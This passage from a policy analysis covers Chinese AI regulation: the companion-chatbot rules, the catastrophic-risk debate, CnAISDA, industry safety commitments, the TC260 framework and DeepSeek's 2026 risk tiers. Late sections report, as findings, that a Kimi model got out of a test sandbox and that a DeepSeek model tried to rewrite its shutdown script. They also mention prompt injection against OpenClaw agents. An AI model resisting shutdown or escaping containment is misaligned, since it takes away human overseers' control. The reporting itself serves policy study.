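The cycle fits the law's history better. Interest in a law grew during the crackdown, faded after ChatGPT and returned after DeepSeek. But it is unclear whether the law now in preparation would tighten anything. Its working title refers to the "healthy development" of AI, and the economic planner has been the one promising it. A confident government could as easily want a law that protects the industry as one that restrains it.

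### What prompted the rules on AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a lover or a relative. The CAC published a draft regulation on them on December 27, 2025. Two months later, while the draft was still being revised, Singer and Sheehan (2026) explained in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* where the draft came from and guessed what would change.

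They describe two kinds of harm behind it. One is addiction, which the Chinese state had long fought in other products by limiting the hours minors could play video games and making mobile internet providers offer a "minor mode." The 2023 generative AI rules mentioned AI addiction only vaguely, and no enforcement followed. The other is suicide and violence, where the best-known cases were American. A Florida mother sued the companion service Character.ai and Google over her son's suicide, and another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. The Character.ai case came up often in Chinese policy discussions, although China had no publicized deaths of this kind.

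China had a different kind of scandal. App stores removed the companion app Glow in 2023 after complaints about sexually suggestive content, according to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*. A product manager at its maker, MiniMax, later said that 80 percent of users had explicit or borderline conversations with the characters they created.

The first official step came in September 2025, when the standards committee TC260 listed "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" among the risks in its safety framework. The draft regulation followed three months later.

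### From draft to final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other agencies issued the final rules on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The table compares the draft in the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) with the final provisions described by Concordia AI and by Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

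| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people | Only ongoing emotional interaction; customer service, question-answering, work, study and research tools exempt |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed for all of it | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
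| A user talks of suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; guardian's consent for other services under age 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt help |
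| Fines | None specified | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation harms life or health |

Some duties survived with little change. When someone has chatted for two hours without a break, providers must remind them how long they have been using the service. Providers must also let users leave as soon as they ask. They must complete a safety assessment before launching a companion service and again when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

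Singer and Sheehan had correctly identified the consent rule as the most likely to be softened or dropped. Existing standards let companies train on conversations unless a user opted out, and almost all companies did so. Requiring each user to opt in would have cut off much of that data. Singer and Sheehan also correctly doubted that the CAC would apply such strict rules to every chatbot, although the draft's definition was broad enough to allow it.

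The Carnegie researchers were less successful in predicting how regulators would define which services the rules cover. They thought the rules might cover a type of behavior instead of a type of product, with a technical standard to define it. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, had proposed such a test. A conversation would count as emotional if it met at least two of three conditions: the system detected the user's emotions, it changed its answers based on the results, and it wrote in a structured, empathetic style. Under that test, the regulation would cover a customer service bot that detected a customer's anger and switched to a gentler script. The final rules exempt customer service by name, so they rely partly on product categories. They also leave "ongoing emotional interaction" vague. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the definitions and propose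 a general formula with a list of examples. A TC260 standard could still supply a behavioral test.

### What the companies did

The largest companies went further than the rules seem to require. ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 166 million, shut down user-built characters around the day the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on June 30. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that some users were mourning characters modeled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. Caixin Global's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) also attributes the shutdowns to the new rules.

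Adults can still find virtual partners elsewhere. ByteDance pointed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running. Only four characters remain in Maoxiang's minor mode: three teachers or tutors and a homework helper. But the app's privacy policy, updated the day the rules took effect, said only that it "may" require age verification, and a child can register with an adult's identity number. The final rules, which were meant to prevent dependence, may therefore have moved many users from general chatbots to apps that specialize in emotional attachment.

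### How well the models predict

Sheehan's funnel fits the companion rules easily. Deaths abroad drew attention to a problem, scholars debated it, and a standards committee and then the CAC wrote text to address it. A model this flexible would fit many other histories too, but his practical advice to watch the people who supply regulators with ideas worked well, because anyone who read TC260's framework in September 2025 had three months' notice of the rules.

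His habit of checking where public comments are sent also helps here. Comments on the companion draft went to the CAC's bureau for network management technology, which apparently had not drafted any of the three earlier regulations. Each bureau has its own contacts, so someone who had followed only the advisers on the earlier rules could have been watching the wrong people.

The cycle is harder to confirm. China did introduce new restrictions when it was confident, as Singer and Sheehan had suggested it might. Besides the companion rules, there was an April 2026 requirement from the industry ministry and nine other bodies that universities, research institutes and companies doing AI work set up ethics committees. Concordia AI notes that the draft had asked for this only "where conditions permit," a qualification the final version dropped.

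But California and New York had also recently passed laws on AI companions, which a Chinese policy cycle can't explain. California's law also requires reminders that the user is talking to a machine, and breaks after three hours. For enforcement, California relies on lawsuits by users, while China relies on supervision by the CAC. Lawmakers in both countries were responding to the same new products and some of the same deaths, which explains the timing of the Chinese rules at least as well as DeepSeek's success does.

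The CAC also softened rules between draft and final text in more than one phase of the cycle. It eased some of companies' duties in the recommendation rules of 2021, the deep synthesis rules of 2022, the generative AI measures of 2023 and now the companion rules. Two of those four came in the Crackdown Era. The 2023 easing was the largest and still looks like a response to ChatGPT, but part of it was probably the CAC's normal practice of asking for a great deal and then negotiating.

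Fines seem to follow the cycle more closely. The final rules raised them in 2021 and added them in 2026, when China's leaders felt strong, and dropped them in 2022 and 2023. But a change in the legal limit could explain the increases more simply. In November 2021 the State Council raised the maximum fine that ministries can set in their own rules from 30,000 yuan to 100,000, or 200,000 where a violation has harmed people's life or health. The CAC set its fines at the new maximum both times. Only a law or a State Council regulation could impose higher fines, which gives officials one practical reason to want the national AI law.

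The government also promotes and restricts AI at the same time. Dong and Wang point out that the State Council's 2025 guidance on AI+ called for faster development of companion apps, yet the CAC drafted restrictions on them before the end of that year. The final rules encourage companions for childcare and for the elderly but ban virtual partners for minors. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by Concordia AI, reports that the five-year plan that began in 2026 gives AI more weight as a source of growth and repeatedly mentions the risk to jobs. Singer and Sheehan expected such a mixture in the Crossroads Era, but a theory of tightening and loosening is little help in predicting how the government will treat particular products.

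The Carnegie researchers' best forecasts, on consent and scope, came from knowing the industry and the CAC well. They reasoned that regulators had spent three years making compliance easier and would not cripple companies competing with American ones. That argument is hard to reconcile with the policy cycle, which would have made a confident CAC more willing to burden companies. Concordia AI had also anticipated that the CAC would drop requirements companies could not meet at scale, without relying on a theory of policy eras.

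### Angela Huyue Zhang's explanation

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has a different explanation for the swings in Chinese technology policy. In *High Wire* (2024), her book on how China regulates big technology companies, she attributes them to the hierarchy of the state. Agencies regulate an industry lightly when the leadership favors it, and problems build up until top leaders intervene. The agencies then compete to show their zeal and go too far. Once the damage to business becomes obvious, the leaders reverse course. In her account, a crackdown can happen even if no one believes that China has caught up with the United States.

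Zhang's model describes the events of 2020 to 2022 well, including how quickly regulators turned on companies they had tolerated for years. It fits the companion rules poorly. No disaster in China preceded them, and the CAC took comments, narrowed its demands and gave companies three months to prepare. Her article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* fits them better. It argues that China's AI rules look stricter than they are and partly serve to signal support for the industry, in which the state has a large stake. This argument is consistent with the low fines and the broad exemptions for ordinary chatbots, but not with the sudden closures at Doubao and Qwen, unless the companies remembered the last crackdown and preferred to give up a feature before they were asked to.

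A serious AI accident in China would help test the two theories against each other. If Zhang is right, the accident would bring a sudden and excessive crackdown even if Chinese models trailed American ones. Singer and Sheehan's cycle implies that officials would hold back if they felt China was behind.

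## China's debate on catastrophic AI risk

Since about 2020, some Chinese scientists have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe if a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, or if a system became so capable that people could no longer correct it or switch it off. China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions hardly address these dangers. Between August 2024 and October 2025, Carnegie researchers published three studies of how far this concern had spread among scientists, officials and party leaders, and a short article on what Chinese companies had promised to do about it.

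### Warnings from scientists

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, argued that concern had grown quickly over the previous two years, first among elite scientists and then in policy circles. His first notable example is a 2021 paper by Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, and several co-authors. They argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, could improve its own design, each improvement would help it make the next one, until it far surpassed human abilities. Without enough countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic." Researchers elsewhere had been debating this argument for years, but Gao's version mattered because of his position. In 2018 he had lectured the Politburo, the party's top leadership body,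 at what was then its only study session on AI.

Also in 2021, a committee advising the science ministry published six ethical norms, including one that AI should remain "always under human control." The norms were nonbinding and came from a single ministry. Meanwhile, the CAC was writing rules about news feeds.

ChatGPT made catastrophic AI risk a mainstream subject in China. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum where leading Chinese computer scientists discussed the safety of frontier AI with Western colleagues. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, spoke about the risks more often and more urgently. That October he co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have also won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Xue Lan, who had chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms,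 was another co-author. They warned of the possible "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Shortly afterward, Yao and three other Chinese scientists signed a joint statement at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, but Yao said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Yao and Zhou Bowen, head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, both called for research to shift toward safety. By then, university groups were publishing a growing number of technical papers on safety, but China's leading AI companies were publishing relatively few, unlike their American competitors.

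Sheehan thinks these scientists matter more to policy than their American counterparts do, because the Chinese government fills its advisory bodies with academics, and company executives are less willing or able to shape public debate. This gives the scientists access, but it doesn't show that anyone in power agrees with them. In an interview for Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan said "we don't really know" what the party's top leaders understood about AI. He could only infer it from the people they listened to. For example, Xi had written Yao a personal letter, but it congratulated him on his scientific career, not his views on extinction.

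Official statements give some further evidence. In October 2023 Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the phrase about human control, so the leadership had endorsed a principle that had previously come from one ministry's advisers. A few weeks later a vice minister attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan considers this a significant step, but not proof that the top leaders had made AI safety a real priority. The declaration imposed no new duties, and Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from international rule-making, so they had a reason to sign whether or not they were worried about the risks.

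### The Third Plenum decision

The most important evidence in the article is one clause in the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting at which top party leaders set economic and social policy about every five years. In the official English translation, the clause calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

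Sheehan concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. The word for safety here, *anquan*, can also mean "security", so on its own the clause could have meant closer censorship of chatbots. He rules that out because the clause is in a subsection on public security that deals with disaster relief and emergency response. It comes after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological threats, and directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity. The decision mentions AI-generated content separately, in another section.

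Texts published in the following weeks were less consistent. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations," but no risks specific to frontier models. An op-ed in the *People's Daily* came closer to the scientists' concerns by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models. However, according to the later Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, its author was an official in Jiangsu Province, so the op-ed is weak evidence of what the central leadership meant.

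Sheehan makes a convincing case that the leaders did not mean content control in this clause, but they could have been thinking of a failed hospital system or a hacked power station, neither of which requires an AI to escape its operators. He admits that the exact risks remain unclear and suggests watching what the government does next. The clearest signal would be a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in 2023 to test advanced models. At the time, there were only rumors of one.

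### CnAISDA

A group of Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 at a side event of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the association's history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

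The founders had seen the British and American institutes open and wanted one of their own. They debated its form and leadership through the second half of 2024, while rival institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai. Several websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a UN audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network," an exact translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later used.

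The other main figures were Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a Tsinghua center on international security. Fu is not listed on the association's website, but she announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, where she wrote that it had been "established with government support." The group is clearly centered at Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number.

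CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. The least expected member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, also under the ministry, which has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or speak for industrial development among so many people concerned with safety.

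The table compares CnAISDA with the British institute, using their account from mid-2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Coalition of existing institutions |
| Link to government | Part of it | Claims its support; exact relationship unclear |
| Budget | £50 million a year | No separate budget apparent |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff apparent |
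| Tests of frontier models | Yes | Only by some members, in their own names |
| Main function | Testing and research, with some work abroad | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

CnAISDA can represent Chinese experts abroad and serve as a contact for foreign institutes. It cannot require Chinese companies to submit models for testing, and it had no laboratory to test them. Several members run evaluations, some testing for politically unwelcome answers and others testing whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but outsiders often can't judge the quality of this work. The coalition also lets the party avoid choosing one institution over its competitors. Cooperation with the United States would be difficult regardless, because the Beijing Academy is on a US trade blacklist.

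The association's name puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have adjusted the emphasis for each audience. The document presented at the launch also differs between the two languages. The English text proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, whereas the Chinese text proposes only to give early warning of such systems. This may be loose translation, but the difference matters because a threshold would make it possible to show that a company had crossed it, which a general warning would not.

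Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's founders sincerely fear catastrophe, but that the government probably supported the group mostly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. They call CnAISDA "a passport to important conversations." They still saw signs that the group was gaining influence at home. The official summary of a second Politburo study session on AI, in April 2025, warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems. This could reflect the founders' advice. But the Third Plenum had asked for AI oversight seven months before CnAISDA appeared, so the leaders may have been moving in this direction anyway.

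The paper leaves open which part of the government backed CnAISDA, though it suggests this might be the NDRC, the economic planner. It also leaves open what CnAISDA would do beyond the work of its members, and whether its founders could turn their success in Paris into domestic policy. It names the World AI Conference in July 2025 as an early test of whether they could influence policy, based on whether top leaders discussed frontier safety seriously and whether concrete commitments followed.

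The result was mixed. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and the organizers released a global action plan with detailed safety proposals but no clear means of carrying them out. The director of an NDRC center also spoke at the plenary, according to the technology site IT之家, which fits the guess about the association's sponsor but doesn't confirm it. The only new commitments were voluntary ones from companies.

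### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and to say what they would do if a model posed those risks. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer among them. In December, CAICT announced AI Safety Commitments signed by seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

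Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two texts and found similar promises, sometimes in identical words. In both, companies promise to red-team their models (attack them as an adversary would), be open about what the models can do, and set up internal safety teams. Singer saw this as "a surprising consensus" and thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He argued that China often starts a domestic project in the party's own language before joining an international one, because officials find an idea more legitimate if it has Chinese roots.

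The Chinese text is more detailed on protecting data and infrastructure, and it has a line on open-source models, which Chinese companies were releasing in large numbers. But it leaves out the red lines, the central part of the Seoul commitments. A company could find in testing that its model can help design a pathogen and still release it without breaking its commitments under the text. Singer suggests that the government did not want to appear to be regulating heavily again so soon after the crackdown on technology companies.

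Singer also expected the commitments to matter because the industry ministry guides the alliance that organized them. He writes that an earlier pledge and recommendations from the alliance "formed the foundation" for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan, who traced those rules in detail, claimed only that the alliance's work had helped the CAC learn about the technology. So the precedent for voluntary promises turning into regulation is weaker than Singer suggests.

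China Media Project objected to his talk of a consensus, arguing that the party wants AI as a source of national strength and keeps its own political goals at the center, which severely limits what individual companies and scientists can do. That is a fair reason not to treat DeepSeek's signature like an independent company's. But this dependence on the state could also make the promises more effective if the party ever decided to enforce them.

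Singer had hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, and two did, 01.AI and MiniMax. At CnAISDA's plenary that July, CAICT and several other members presented an expanded version of the Chinese commitments. It added sections on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI, and CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing, IT之家 reported.

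### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official statement on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the standards committee that also wrote the test for chatbots. TC260 published the framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters wrote in the first version that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

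Sheehan and Singer (2025) examined the second version in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 and the national computer emergency response center released it under the CAC's guidance, and its acknowledgments list many of the country's main technical institutes, laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer therefore treat it as the view of China's AI policy community more than of one agency. The drafters pair each of nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures.

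The drafters discussed open models, whose weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) anyone can download and modify, at much greater length than before. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. One risk is that a flaw in a popular model will spread to every product built on it. The other is misuse, since open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" The drafters proposed only that developers better assess how flaws spread, which does not address misuse by criminals. Even naming the problem was significant, because Chinese companies had built much of their international reputation on open models.

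The drafters also warned that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive material in those fields out of training data. They added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in an AI's intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control. They said humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and systems should have "circuit breakers" and a one-click control for extreme situations. None of these controls would help if a system had learned to get around its off switch, which is the case that worries Yao. Hong Yanqing, the TC260 member who later proposed a test for emotional chatbots, wrote that the discussion of extreme risks was one of the most important changes.

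Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A model that runs part of an electricity grid would be graded as a higher risk than the same model in a small translation app. The drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme. It suits products such as medical software better than open models, because a developer who releases a model's weights can't know who will use them or for what. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal grading standard.

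The framework is non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. They note that TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards only four months after the framework's first version and had since completed some, on labeling AI-generated content. The labeling standards show how fast TC260 can work when the CAC already wants a rule, but they are weak evidence that the warnings on weapons and loss of control will become rules too. Labeling had been a legal duty since the deep synthesis rules, and it serves the party's interest in controlling information.

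Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience was Chinese ministries, standards writers and developers, and they are probably right. They also considered whether it was mostly diplomacy aimed at foreigners. Both versions came with an official English translation, and TC260 said it had written the first to carry out Xi's global initiative. But the CAC released version 2.0 during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, although a meeting of the UN General Assembly was a week away.

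TC260 published version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, again at the start of cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI has already begun to show an accelerating loop of self-improvement, the danger Gao had raised in 2021. The drafters call for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. They also added an appendix on the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The opening section still makes innovation and development the "first priority."

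### Real concern, diplomacy or political control

Few people in this debate doubt that scientists like Yao are worried. They disagree about whether party leaders are worried too, and about whether official warnings will ever restrain a developer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that China's concern about catastrophic risk is real. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists public statements going back several years. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments." Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino," an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference, which no Chinese president had attended before,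 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." The language has been consistent, and more senior people now use it. But the list includes almost no actions. Many of the statements were addressed to foreigners, and several of the speakers are scientists who don't make policy.

Others see China's interest in AI safety as mainly diplomatic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States and China will eventually have to cooperate on catastrophic risks. But in an article quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, he rates China's "willingness to make and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety" as low. Carnegie's work partly supports him. Singer and colleagues attribute the government's backing for CnAISDA mostly to its wish to be included in international discussions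 of AI, and Sheehan left open whether China signed the Bletchley declaration out of concern or as a geopolitical maneuver.

In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, calls China's AI governance "an instrument of political control" that is "not about safety in the Western sense." He cites, among other evidence, the duty to reflect socialist values and Framework 2.0, which lists "challenges to existing social order" as a risk. He also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, which is a serious mark against any company that had promised to test its models for severe threats.

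Remler is right that the binding rules put content control first. But his account of the framework is selective, because it also covers biological weapons and AI that escapes human control, which have nothing to do with censorship. The party's desire for political control and its concern about safety can also reinforce each other. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. The party has its own reasons to fear such an AI, since it tolerates no rival centers of power.

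A specialist interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 said that Chinese leaders had moved AI safety much higher on their agenda, but "they haven't made up their mind on what they think of it." This description fits the evidence better than any of the positions above. Expert bodies close to the government seem similarly undecided. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. This is a real disagreement with Yao about timing and doesn't necessarily mean that the think tank is insincere. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly observes that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That view also helps explain why many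 Chinese commentators have been suspicious of American calls to slow AI down.

### What regulators did in 2026

In 2026 Chinese officials paid most attention to AI agents, partly because of OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a person's computer and accounts. Millions of people in China installed it in March. The national computer emergency response center warned that instructions hidden in a web page could make OpenClaw leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," which drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. These warnings were about ordinary security risks and had little to do with extinction.

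The CAC and other agencies then issued guidelines on AI agents in May. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. That risk, which would include an agent deleting the wrong files, is much narrower than the scenario in the framework.

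One official Chinese report proposed eight standards for AI agents and gave six of them priority over the next year or two. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report deals mainly with leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, although some measures for limiting an agent's autonomy suggest a concern about human control. These measures could also help against worse dangers, because being able to reliably interrupt an agent makes it safer whether it is making a mistake or secretly pursuing its own goals.

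The sources on China's 2026 rules describe no binding requirement for developers to test a model for help with weapons or resistance to shutdown before releasing it. Current standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT opened its first round of 2026 evaluations by inviting companies to register, so a company with a worrying model can stay away. For chatbots and political content, by contrast, the CAC has had a pass mark since 2024 and has its own teams to audit the results. This difference is the skeptics' best argument, because it shows what Chinese regulators do when a risk matters to them.

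In September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin named advanced American models from Anthropic and OpenAI as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security across the board, according to The Straits Times. He fears foreign attackers with better tools. Scientists have moved somewhat closer to that concern. At the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in London in April 2026, Yao, Bengio and others warned that people with limited skills could have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Cyberattacks are probably the catastrophic risk that the security ministry and concerned scientists can most easily agree on.

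### What developers did in 2026

Companies changed more visibly than the rules did. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot restricted use of its Kimi models for hacking, and ByteDance created a safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

Test results were less reassuring. In May Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The Straits Times reports that in the same month Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The incident shows that the framework's passages on loss of control now describe Chinese products too. It isn't evidence that Chinese developers are unusually careless, since American models had done similar things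 that summer.

DeepSeek took the most detailed step on December 3, when it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that, for each area, the company compares a new model with those already available and places it in one of three tiers.

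| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the frontier of closed models | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Proof of an ample safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

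Under the policy, DeepSeek has red lines and says it will not release a model whose risk is unacceptable, which Singer found missing from the 2024 commitments. Some of the categories come from a risk framework written by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The laboratory is a member of CnAISDA. Singer and his co-authors hoped that ideas from China's safety researchers would reach a leading developer without a treaty or a law, and the policy is the clearest case of this so far.

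DeepSeek will also approve online services and downloadable weights separately, and test models meant for download without the protective filters that it runs on its own servers. Anyone who downloads a model gets it without those filters. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12 percent of the time with the filters on and 40 percent of the time without them.

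A weakness of these tiers is that they rank a model against its competitors, so the bar for extra scrutiny rises whenever another company releases something more capable. If a rival's open model could already help someone plan a biological attack, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into the lowest tier. The ordinary safety evaluation might still catch the problem, but the ethics committee would not have to approve the release. DeepSeek could argue that one more such model adds little danger once another is freely available, but if every developer reasoned this way, they would all keep releasing dangerous models.

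DeepSeek also supervises itself, through a committee of at least seven members from management and teams such as security, law, policy and products. The committee invites outside experts only when it considers them necessary. Liu writes that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will strictly keep such promises, especially when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. DeepSeek has built its reputation on giving away its best models, and the policy would require it to withhold one that failed the test.

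## Proposals for an international scientific panel on AI, and the panel the UN built

By the fall of 2023, Chinese and Western scientists were signing joint warnings about AI, but governments had no common source for judging how far the warnings were justified. They had had such a source on climate change since 1988. Two Carnegie papers, published in October 2023 and August 2024, proposed creating something similar for AI through scientific assessments, which are periodic expert reviews of what researchers know about a problem, meant to inform governments rather than set rules. The UN has since created a panel for this purpose, which released its first findings in July 2026.

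### The 2023 proposal

Carnegie published the first proposal on October 27, 2023, a few days before the summit at Bletchley Park. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, signed it with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, the historian Philip Zelikow, Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who each ran an AI company.

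In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) called for a new organization to regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what dangers follow. It would estimate when the technology might reach particular milestones, and track technical and policy measures against the risks. At first it would only establish facts. It would help develop ways of measuring AI's progress where researchers had not agreed on any.

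The proposal is vague about membership. The signatories wanted experts from around the world who could pool knowledge from companies, universities, governments and civil society, but they did not say how many there would be or who would choose them. They also wanted "responsible governments" to trust the research, but did not say which governments those were or whether they included China.

The signatories wanted the panel to deal only with safety and security, which they considered the most urgent problem, and to leave everything else to other bodies. It would have no power to regulate or make policy.

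Under one of their principles, the panel would protect companies' intellectual property so that all the major developers would be comfortable sharing detailed information with it. Private companies hold much of the evidence about AI, a difficulty that climate scientists largely don't have. But a panel that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason not to offend them, and outside scientists can't check a conclusion that relies on confidential data.

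The signatories left funding, international support, the governance structure and protection from politicization for further discussion. These are the hardest parts of building such a panel, so the proposal mostly lists aims rather than setting out a design.

### What it took from the IPCC

The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research on global warming but does none of its own. Its scientists divide into working groups, read the peer-reviewed literature and write long reports. Representatives of 195 governments then approve a short summary for policymakers, line by line. The whole process usually takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), Carnegie's second paper on the subject.

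Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC much of its political weight. A government that has accepted a sentence about rising temperatures can't easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. But governments can also delay sentences they dislike, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

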